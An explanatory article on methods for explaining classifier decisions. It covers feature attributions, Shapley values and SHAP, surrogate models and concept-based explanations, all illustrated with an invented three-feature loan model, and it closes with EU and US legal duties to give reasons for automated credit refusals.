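# Three ways to explain a classifier's decisions: tracing inputs, approximating the model and re-expressing it in human concepts

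## What a classifier is and what it means to explain one

A classifier is a trained program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Lenders use classifiers to separate applicants likely to repay from those likely to default, and hospitals use them to sort scans by diagnosis. The program receives the input as a list of features, which are individual pieces of information such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a single pixel of a photograph. The classifier uses the features to compute a numerical score for each class, and a simple rule turns the scores into a decision, usually by choosing the class with the highest score. For example, a photograph might score 0.85 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so the program returns "cat".

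Developers produce the scoring formula by training the model on data rather than writing it by hand. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) describes the usual procedure, supervised learning, in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. Developers collect examples with correct labels, such as animal photographs marked "cat" or "dog". An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to minimise errors on those examples. The developers keep some labelled examples out of training to test the model afterwards. Training and testing both depend only on the model's outputs, so nothing in the procedure pushes the model towards a calculation that a person could follow.

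Anyone can read a formula with a few variables. A large neural network is harder to follow because it passes the features through many layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that such a model's internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values, which may well be more than people can comprehend. Speith (2022) adds in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that even someone with access to every parameter of a deep network most likely does not understand it. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing proprietary systems, which their makers may fully understand, from systems too complex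 for anyone to understand. They also note that opacity comes in degrees and depends partly on what the reader already knows.

### Three types of explanation

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each input feature a number that estimates its importance to that prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) formally defines the explanation as a list of D numbers, e₁ to e_D, one for each of the input's D features. For images, researchers usually draw these numbers as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

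The numbers depend on a comparison with a reference input, called the baseline. To say that an applicant's income lowered a score, one has to say which other income would have left it higher. Images show the difficulty clearly, because nobody can remove a pixel, only give it another value. Mittelstadt and his co-authors note that if the method compares the image with a plain grey one, grey pixels appear to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy instead, only fine texture appears to matter and colour seems irrelevant. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods, including Shapley values from game theory, and conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to mathematical assumptions of this sort, and that researchers should report those assumptions.

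A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the classifier, often a short decision tree or a weighted sum. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the general recipe. Among all models g of some readable kind, choose the one that minimises

L(g, f) + λR(g)

where f is the classifier, L measures how far g's outputs lie from f's, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much accuracy of imitation one will give up for simplicity. The target is the classifier's output and never the truth, so a good surrogate reproduces the classifier's mistakes along with everything else. Its fidelity is the degree to which the two sets of outputs match. A surrogate may have high fidelity and still reach its outputs by a quite different route.

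Concept-based explanations describe a classifier's decisions using concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise, such as "striped". A concept need not be a feature of the input; no single pixel is striped, for example. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) by default counts any notion that natural language can describe as a concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function c that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). It splits the classifier into two stages, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into activations at some layer and g turns those activations into class scores. To detect stripes, a researcher looks for a function e that takes the activations and closely matches people's judgements, so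 that e(h(x)) ≈ c(x).

Success at this shows that the activations carry information about stripes. Finding out whether stripes affect the score for "zebra" requires another measurement, such as how the score changes as the activations move in the direction that stands for the concept (a concept activation vector).

The types overlap. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, give the example of LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single input and presents the surrogate's weights as feature scores. Kůr and his co-authors analyse a less obvious mixture. Some methods search the activations for concepts without using human labels. An encoder rewrites the activations as a short list of candidate concepts, a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list, and the method computes how much each concept contributed to the class score. The contributions explain the classifier's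 score on the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its original score, so the explanation is an attribution over concepts computed on a surrogate.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the average (root-mean-square) difference between the rebuilt classifier's output and the original's is at most L times the error in the rebuilt activations, where L is the fastest rate at which g's output can change with its input. This guarantee does not extend to the concepts' names, which people assign afterwards by looking at images on which each candidate concept is strong.

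### Scope and timing

A local explanation covers one prediction, or a few inputs close together, while a global one covers the classifier's behaviour over all inputs. Attributions are mostly local, though an analyst can average them over many cases. Surrogates can be local or global. Dembinsky and colleagues place concepts somewhere between the two, since finding stripes in one photograph is local, while the part stripes play in recognising zebras is global. The distinction applies even to models that look readable. Speith notes that a very large decision tree can be too big to understand as a whole, although the path one case takes through it remains easy to trace.

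Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to supply any. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree, a rule list or a scoring system. Concept bottleneck models are also of this kind. They first predict named concepts, then predict the class from those concepts alone. Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and that post-hoc explanations are inadequate substitutes because they necessarily misdescribe the model. The usual reply is that interpretable models predict less well. Räz cites results suggesting that interpretable and other models perform about equally on tabular data, and he accepts that we should choose the interpretable model where this holds.

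Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that those who call a method "inherently interpretable" must verify that it is. Their example is attention, a set of weights that many language models compute over the words of a text. Some researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation of the output, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

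### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also drew a distinction that much of the later debate depends on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reaches its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

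An explanation can help people without being accurate, as an invented case in the same paper shows. Suppose a program highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Asking experts whether an explanation is accurate doesn't solve the problem, since a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heat map may mean that the classifier is relying on the wrong part of the image or that the explanation method has failed, and the map looks the same in both cases.

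Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which would make fidelity evidence of faithfulness. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the highest-scoring parts should change the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all three, and the first looks especially weak because different calculations can produce the same answers.

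They propose judging how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. Six years later, researchers still had no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

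### Competing classifications

Other kinds of explanation besides attributions, surrogates and concepts include similar training examples, counterfactuals (slightly changed inputs that would have received a different decision) and written rationales. Researchers disagree on how to group all these. Dembinsky and colleagues' review of ways to evaluate explanations lists five types, while Vidal and Ferry's survey of optimisation methods lists four families, which do not include concepts.

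| What the explanation consists of | Dembinsky and colleagues | Vidal and Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each feature | Feature attributions | Feature-attribution explanations |
| A simpler model | White-box surrogates, local or global | Global surrogates |
| Human concepts | Concept explanations | No family |
| Representative training cases | Example explanations | Prototype-based explanations |
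| A changed input with a different decision | Example explanations | Feature-subset explanations |
| Text | Natural language explanations | No family |

The two lists serve different purposes. A reviewer of evaluation methods needs to know which tests fit which kind of output, whereas Vidal and Ferry group methods by the question each one answers: which features matter, how much each contributes, or which training cases best account for the decision. Papers also classify the same method differently, so a method's category is a poor guide to what it can establish. Speith compared eleven papers that classify explanations and found LIME filed under surrogate models in one, "explanation by simplification" in another and feature importance in a third.

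### Approximations as explanations

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) frames the philosophical question behind the classifications in terms of surrogates: why does a simple model that resembles a complicated one count as an explanation of it?

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare an approximation of a classifier to a scientific model. Newtonian physics is false at very small and very large scales, but engineers rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. An approximation of a classifier is likewise useful only if its users know which inputs it holds for, where it fails and where nobody has checked. They complain that much work on explainable AI provides the approximation without this information, so a lay recipient may mistake a description of a small part of the classifier's behaviour for a description of all of it.

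They illustrate the danger with insects. Someone believes a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. The person still believes this after learning that it has three wings, since a bee can lose a wing, but may decide it is a fly after learning that it has two. A spider would need eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can express this, because the effect of a wing depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs.

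For people affected by a decision, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter prefer contrastive explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the outcome to change. A computer can check such a statement exactly against the classifier. They concede that a single alternative input may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes that a surrogate, like a scientific theory, should fit all the available data, which means reproducing every output of the classifier observed so far. Ordinary surrogates do not meet this requirement, because people accept some error in them.

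Räz is more permissive about what counts as an explanation. He starts from the question being asked. "Why did this applicant get this result?", "Which nearby inputs would get a different one?" and "Which model produced it?" are all legitimate, and they call for different information. In his view an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in fact, and these requirements conflict. The full history of a prediction, with all the training data and parameters, is entirely factual but useless because nobody can grasp it. Simplifying it makes it graspable but less accurate. Räz accepts this if the simplification is labelled as one, though he adds that later authors often drop the label. He therefore defends several notions of explanation, but he hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, so that the person asking can't freely decide what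 counts as an answer.

This pluralism makes it important to separate the question an explanation answers from the way it is calculated. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that a post-hoc explanation is a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, much as an average is a short summary of a dataset. Someone can compute a statistic correctly and still misread it, as scientists often do when they take a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. They find it clear which question a counterfactual answers, but not which question a feature attribution answers. Attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

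Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation is a finding about the model and never, by itself, about the world. A network might predict a disease accurately from a substance in the blood that plays no part in causing it. A perfect explanation would show that the network relies on the substance, but a doctor who concluded that removing it would cure patients would be wrong. Finding out whether the substance causes the disease takes outside evidence, such as an experiment, however accurate the predictions or faithful the explanation. Assessing any explanation of a classifier therefore involves asking what question someone wanted answered, what the method computed, and what follows from the result.

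## One refused loan explained in three ways

An invented bank decides on loans from three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady job (x₁), low debt (x₂) and a long history with the bank (x₃). Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The classifier computes the score

f = 0.1 + 0.3·x₁ + 0.5·x₂·x₃

and approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or more. Because the last term is a product, low debt and a long history add 0.5 together and nothing separately. Three such features allow only eight possible applicants.

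| Job, low debt, long history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.1 | refuse |
| (1,0,0) | 0.4 | refuse |
| (0,1,0) | 0.1 | refuse |
| (0,0,1) | 0.1 | refuse |
| (1,1,0) | 0.4 | refuse |
| (1,0,1) | 0.4 | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | 0.6 | approve |
| (1,1,1) | 0.9 | approve |

The applicant in this example has a steady job and low debt but joined the bank recently. Her input is (1,1,0) and her score is 0.4, so the bank refuses her. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. This model can be understood without a special method, which makes it useful for trying the methods out, because a reader can check each result against the formula.

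### The gradient

The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each feature rises slightly while the others stay fixed. For this formula it is (0.3, 0.5·x₃, 0.5·x₂), or (0.3, 0, 0.5) for the refused applicant. A yes-or-no feature can't rise slightly, but the formula is a straight line in each feature when the others are fixed, so each entry also equals the change in score when that feature goes from 0 to 1. A long history would raise the applicant's score from 0.4 to 0.9. Without her job, her score would be 0.3 lower. The entry for debt is zero because her short history makes the product x₂·x₃ zero whatever her debt.

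That zero applies only to her present situation. At (1,1,1) the gradient is (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), so if she built up a history while letting her debts grow, she would be back at 0.4.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining single decisions with the gradient of the class probability. The gradient has one entry per feature. The entry's sign shows whether raising the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly. They tested this on a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because one has smaller petals than the target species and the other has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole classifier would not show that difference.

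The method needs a score because a bare decision stays the same under almost every small change to the input, which makes its gradient zero nearly everywhere and therefore uninformative. For classifiers that output only a label, Baehrens and his co-authors fit a second classifier that imitates the first and produces probabilities, then use the gradient of this surrogate as the attribution.

The gradient also depends on units. If a bank recorded debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the gradient's entry for debt would be a thousand times smaller, though the classifier's decisions would be the same.

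### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, as a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together in a cooperative game. For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is the payoff. The calculation starts with a chosen baseline applicant and switches one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, recording the change in score at each step. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so the calculation covers every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score when that feature is switched, taken over all the orders.

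With (0,0,0) as the baseline, the starting score is 0.1. The order in which we switch the features to the refused applicant's values makes no difference. Her job adds 0.3. Low debt adds nothing because her history stays short throughout, and her history adds nothing because it is also 0 in the baseline. The Shapley values are therefore (0.3, 0, 0), which add up to the difference between her score of 0.4 and the baseline score of 0.1.

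A longer history, with nothing else changed, would get her the loan, but if the bank sent her these numbers, she might conclude that her history had nothing to do with the refusal. The calculation correctly divides up the difference between her score and that of someone with no job, high debt and a short history. Her history is also short, so it can't account for any of that difference. Later work has proved that such mismatches also occur outside toy examples.

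An approved customer, (1,1,1), shows why the averaging is needed. Against the same baseline, whichever of the two features in the product changes last is credited with the whole 0.5.

| Order of changes | Job | Low debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, debt, history | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| job, history, debt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| debt, job, history | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| debt, history, job | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
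| history, job, debt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| history, debt, job | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same result. For d features,

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant who has the real applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. For low debt, the only sets that matter are {history}, with weight 1/6, and {job, history}, with weight 1/3. In both cases low debt adds 0.5, so its value is 0.5 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.25.

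Three features require eight mixed applicants, and twenty require more than a million, so software usually uses a random sample of orders or mixed applicants. However, Sarpong and Commey describe a faster exact method for classifiers built from decision trees.

### The axioms

People who use the Shapley value usually justify it by its axioms, the conditions that no other way of dividing the payoff meets. The common modern list has four:

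- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always contribute the same amount receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the score receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

Shapley himself needed only three. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states them, the efficiency condition already covers players who contribute nothing.

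The loan formula shows why only one division satisfies these conditions. The approved customer's lead over the baseline consists of 0.3 from the job alone and 0.5 from low debt and long history together. In the job's part, the other two features are dummies, so by efficiency the job gets all 0.3. In the joint part, the job is the dummy and the other two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 0.25. By linearity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares in the two parts. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which works the same way: every game is a sum of simple games that have a nonzero value only when all the members of some group take part, and the axioms determine how to divide each one's value.

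The even split is a rule of fairness, though, and nothing in the classifier corresponds to it. Changing one feature of one applicant always moves the score by 0, 0.3 or 0.5, never by 0.25. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) extends this objection. It argues that the Shapley value agrees with common intuition when a model simply adds up the effects of its features, but that for other models it does not tell people which changes to the input would move the prediction most. Its example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Replacing each missing feature with its average over the data makes the product zero until the last feature is added, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

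### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee brought several earlier methods into one framework called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They consider explanations that add a constant and one number per feature, and require three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's output for the case being explained. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its number doesn't fall. They state that only the Shapley values have all three properties, and that symmetry, a further condition in an earlier game theory theorem, is redundant.

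Symmetry is in fact necessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that also works for the loan. Suppose the bank always changes the features in the order job, debt, history and skips the averaging. The approved customer then gets (0.3, 0, 0.5). These numbers add up correctly and the fixed-order method meets the other two conditions, but the numbers are not the Shapley values. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also found a counterexample and proved the theorem with symmetry restored. Requiring symmetry is a small restriction for users, since few would want a method that favours a feature for its place in a list.

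Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They told participants that a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. In another task, three men earned money according to the best of their three quiz results. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two competing methods. This is good evidence that the Shapley value matches how people share out credit, but weaker evidence that it helps them learn how a model behaves. For example, each symptom gets a value of +1 for the patient with both, although curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

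### The baseline

The axioms apply only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes Shapley values as unique for a given model, input and value function (v in the formula above). Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason for choosing any one version of Shapley values, because so many versions are in use and their results differ so much.

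The refused applicant's values change completely with the baseline. Compared with the approved customer (1,1,1), she differs only in her history, so her values are (0, 0, −0.5). One can also compute the values against each member of a group and average them.

| Baseline | Its score | Job | Low debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
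| All eight applicants, averaged | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| The two approved applicants, averaged | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.5 |

Her score of 0.4 is 0.025 above the average of all eight applicants. The values measured against that average add up to this difference, so they explain why she scored slightly better than average, not why the bank refused her. *Do not explain without context* (2021) makes the same point with an invented lender whose average customer is a defaulter. When one customer is compared with all customers, his wages count in his favour and his savings against him. The values change when he is compared only with those who repaid, and the paper argues that this comparison is the useful one for somebody asking how to get credit.

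What an all-zero baseline means depends on how a programmer coded the data. If the bank had recorded "no steady job", "high debt" and "short history" instead, a row of zeros would describe its best customer, and the same software would return −0.5 for history. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

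Sundararajan and Najmi think this freedom can be useful. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, so that only features within her power receive credit or blame. The suggestion is of limited use in this example because every such baseline is another refused applicant. She can't acquire a long history quickly, and no applicant without one scores above 0.4.

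SHAP's original definition handles absent features differently again, defining v(S) as the average score among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. Merrick and Taly (2019) show the consequences in *The Explanation Game* with an imaginary removal firm. Ninety per cent of its applicants are men, half of all applicants are good at lifting, and every good lifter is a man. The firm's model hires all men and ignores lifting. For a man who lifts well, the original definition gives 0.05 to each feature, because learning that somebody lifts well also reveals that he is a man. Someone checking the model for discrimination would wrongly conclude that it used both features equally. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating SHAP values, draws absent features from the data without regard to the features present, so it gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting.

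Merrick and Taly then change the model so that it hires only men who lift well. The rule treats the two features identically, but Kernel SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because most applicants are men. Drawing absent values uniformly from all possible values instead gives each feature 0.375.

The original definition works particularly badly for exact measurements such as income. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's values, any single feature identifies her. The first feature in any order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same amount. For a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, the definition gave non-zero values to the ignored inputs. These results favour stating the baseline explicitly, though they can't determine which baseline to use.

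### Surrogates for the loan classifier

A surrogate for one case needs neighbours to fit. Take the refused applicant and the three people who differ from her in a single feature. Their four scores determine a linear model exactly:

g = 0.1 + 0.3·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 0.5·x₃

The weights equal the gradient, since both measure the effect of single changes from the same starting point. LIME, the best-known method of this type, instead draws many random neighbours and gives the closer ones more influence.

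Another option is to fit a linear model to all eight applicants at once, minimising the squared errors. The result is

g = −0.025 + 0.3·x₁ + 0.25·x₂ + 0.25·x₃

and the job now has the largest weight.

| Applicant | Classifier | Fitted to her neighbours | Fitted to all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.225 |
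| (1,1,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |

The neighbourhood model gets six scores exactly right but scores the two people who combine a long history with high debt far too high. It was fitted to four cases, and none of them has that combination, so its perfect fit to those cases does not reveal the error. The model fitted to everyone is wrong by 0.125 for every applicant. It accounts for about 77 per cent of the variance in the scores, but with the bank's threshold of 0.5 it matches only five of the eight decisions. It approves the refused applicant, so it can hardly explain why the bank refused her.

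Its weights are the same as the approved customer's Shapley values against (0,0,0). Lundberg and Lee proved a general connection: Shapley values are the weights of a linear surrogate fitted to mixtures of the input and the baseline, if the fit is exact at both ends and gives a mixture with k of the d features present the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d,k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With three features, all six mixtures between the ends have a weight of 1/3. The fit to all eight applicants uses equal weights and doesn't force the ends to match, and it gives the same three numbers only because no product in the formula has more than two features. For the product of all three features, the Shapley values would be 1/3 each and the equal-weight fit would give 1/4 each. Still, the theorem means that a list of Shapley values is both an attribution and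 a surrogate. Lundberg and Lee accordingly call any explanation of a prediction an "explanation model".

A surrogate can also imitate only the model's decisions, not its scores. A small decision tree that approves applicants with low debt and a long history, and refuses everyone else, matches all eight decisions, so its fidelity to them is perfect. It leaves out the job, which moves every applicant's score by 0.3 but never across the threshold. Yet the job was the only feature that got any credit in the applicant's first set of Shapley values.

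A trivial rule can also have high fidelity. The rule "always refuse" matches six of the eight decisions, one more than the linear model fitted to everyone. If the classifier refused nine out of ten of the bank's real applicants, the same rule would have a fidelity of 90 per cent. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a trivial rule on the same people.

### Concepts for the loan classifier

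Suppose the bank defines a "reliable borrower" as someone with both low debt and a long history, and writes c for this concept, so that c = x₂·x₃. The bank approves exactly the reliable borrowers, and its formula becomes

f = 0.1 + 0.3·x₁ + 0.5·c

The explanation no longer contains a product, so we don't have to decide how to share 0.5 between two features. The approved customer gets 0.3 for her job and 0.5 for being a reliable borrower. This explanation is simpler because the complicated part is now in the definition of "reliable borrower". An applicant who wants to know how to become one still has to ask about debt and history.

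The definition's perfect match with the eight decisions is evidence for the definition but not for the name "reliable borrower". It would match just as well under the name "careful saver" or no name. Most people would take "not a reliable borrower" to mean that someone had missed payments, but the classifier has no information about payments. A person who repaid every loan for twenty years at another bank and then moved to this one would fail the definition, while a long-standing customer with low debt and several missed payments would meet it. To test the name, the bank would have to ask people who know the applicants which of them are reliable and compare their answers with c.

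"Established customer", defined as a long history with the bank, is a less misleading label, but it matches only six of the eight decisions. It is wrong about the two people with a long history and high debt. The neighbourhood model makes the same two mistakes because it approves everyone with a long history. "Always refuse" has the same fidelity and is wrong about the two people whom the bank approves. "Established customer" is much more useful to the refused applicant, because becoming one would get her the loan, provided she kept her debt low. "Always refuse" predicts her result correctly but gives her no reason for it.

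### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from explaining the score in one case and the decision in another. Shapley values can be computed for either. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the approved customer's values against the baseline (0,0,0) are (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the job's value, which was the largest for the score, drops to zero. The refused applicant's values are all zero because the baseline applicant would be refused too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and its accept-or-reject decision. They found that the explanations could differ on which feature mattered most and even on whether a feature counted for or against.

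The other differences come from the choice of baseline, neighbourhood and vocabulary. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that only her job puts her ahead of a person with no job, high debt and a short history. It could also truthfully tell her that only her short history separates her from its best customers, or that her job made no difference to the decision.

Calculating more accurately won't show which of these answers to use. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend settling the question before computing anything, in particular whom the person wants to be compared with. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her when it accepted others is using the approved applicants as her baseline, and compared with them, her history accounts for −0.5.

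## Credit refusals and what input scores tell an applicant

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know the reasons. Her complaint led to a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on what a person can demand to know about an automated decision.

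The company had already sent CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But that score showed very good credit standing, whereas the operator had turned her down for poor credit. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the company had not told her enough. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more and the Vienna city council declined to enforce it. CK sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

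The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of the right. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions so that they can contest them, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. The company therefore had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement, but complexity did not excuse the company from explaining. The court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the real assessment differed from the favourable score, the company had to explain that too. If it claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed material to the supervisory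 authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against CK's.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. Weighting a few personal details equally sounds like a plausible way to compute a score, but if that method gave CK a good score, it does not explain the refusal.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, as the trade body America's Credit Unions notes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

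The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

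This duty is still in force, though the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on applying it to AI. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could pick reasons from its sample checklist only if those were the specific and accurate ones. In May 2025 it withdrew that circular, an earlier one on complex algorithms and 65 other documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and leaves the statute and the regulation unchanged. The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lists three changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes and do not affect the statement of reasons.

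The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal when a lender uses a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and report the largest shortfalls. The group can be either the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The two methods can give different main reasons for the same refusal, and a notice based on either would comply. Suppose someone gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for income. If people who just passed average 25 on each, the main reason under the first method is residence. If all applicants average 12 for residence and 30 for income, the main reason under the second is income.

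On a scorecard that adds up points, this method is a feature attribution. A factor's Shapley value, measured against a group, equals the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average for it, so the residence value in the first comparison is −15. Feature attributions therefore seem like a natural way to extend scorecard reasons to classifiers that don't award separate points for each factor.

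### Integrated gradients

SHAP is one candidate for this job. Another is integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017 for models that have a gradient. The gradient at an applicant's own position shows only what small changes would do there. Integrated gradients instead follow a straight line from a baseline x′ to the applicant x, and average the gradient along the way:

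IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant, ∂f/∂xⱼ is the gradient's entry for feature j, and the factor in front is the difference between the applicant's value for feature j and the baseline value.

The invented bank's formula is 0.1 + 0.3·x₁ + 0.5·x₂·x₃. Along the straight line from the baseline (0,0,0) to the approved customer (1,1,1), all three features equal the same value α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient's entry for the job is always 0.3. Its entry for low debt is 0.5·x₃, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. The entry for history also averages 0.25. The resulting scores are (0.3, 0.25, 0.25), the same as the Shapley values.

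The two methods can differ. Suppose the bank's formula contained 0.5·x₂²·x₃ instead. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so all eight possible applicants would keep their scores and their Shapley values. But integrated gradients would now give about 0.33 to low debt and 0.17 to history, because the line passes through impossible applicants, such as one with half a long history, for whom the two formulas disagree.

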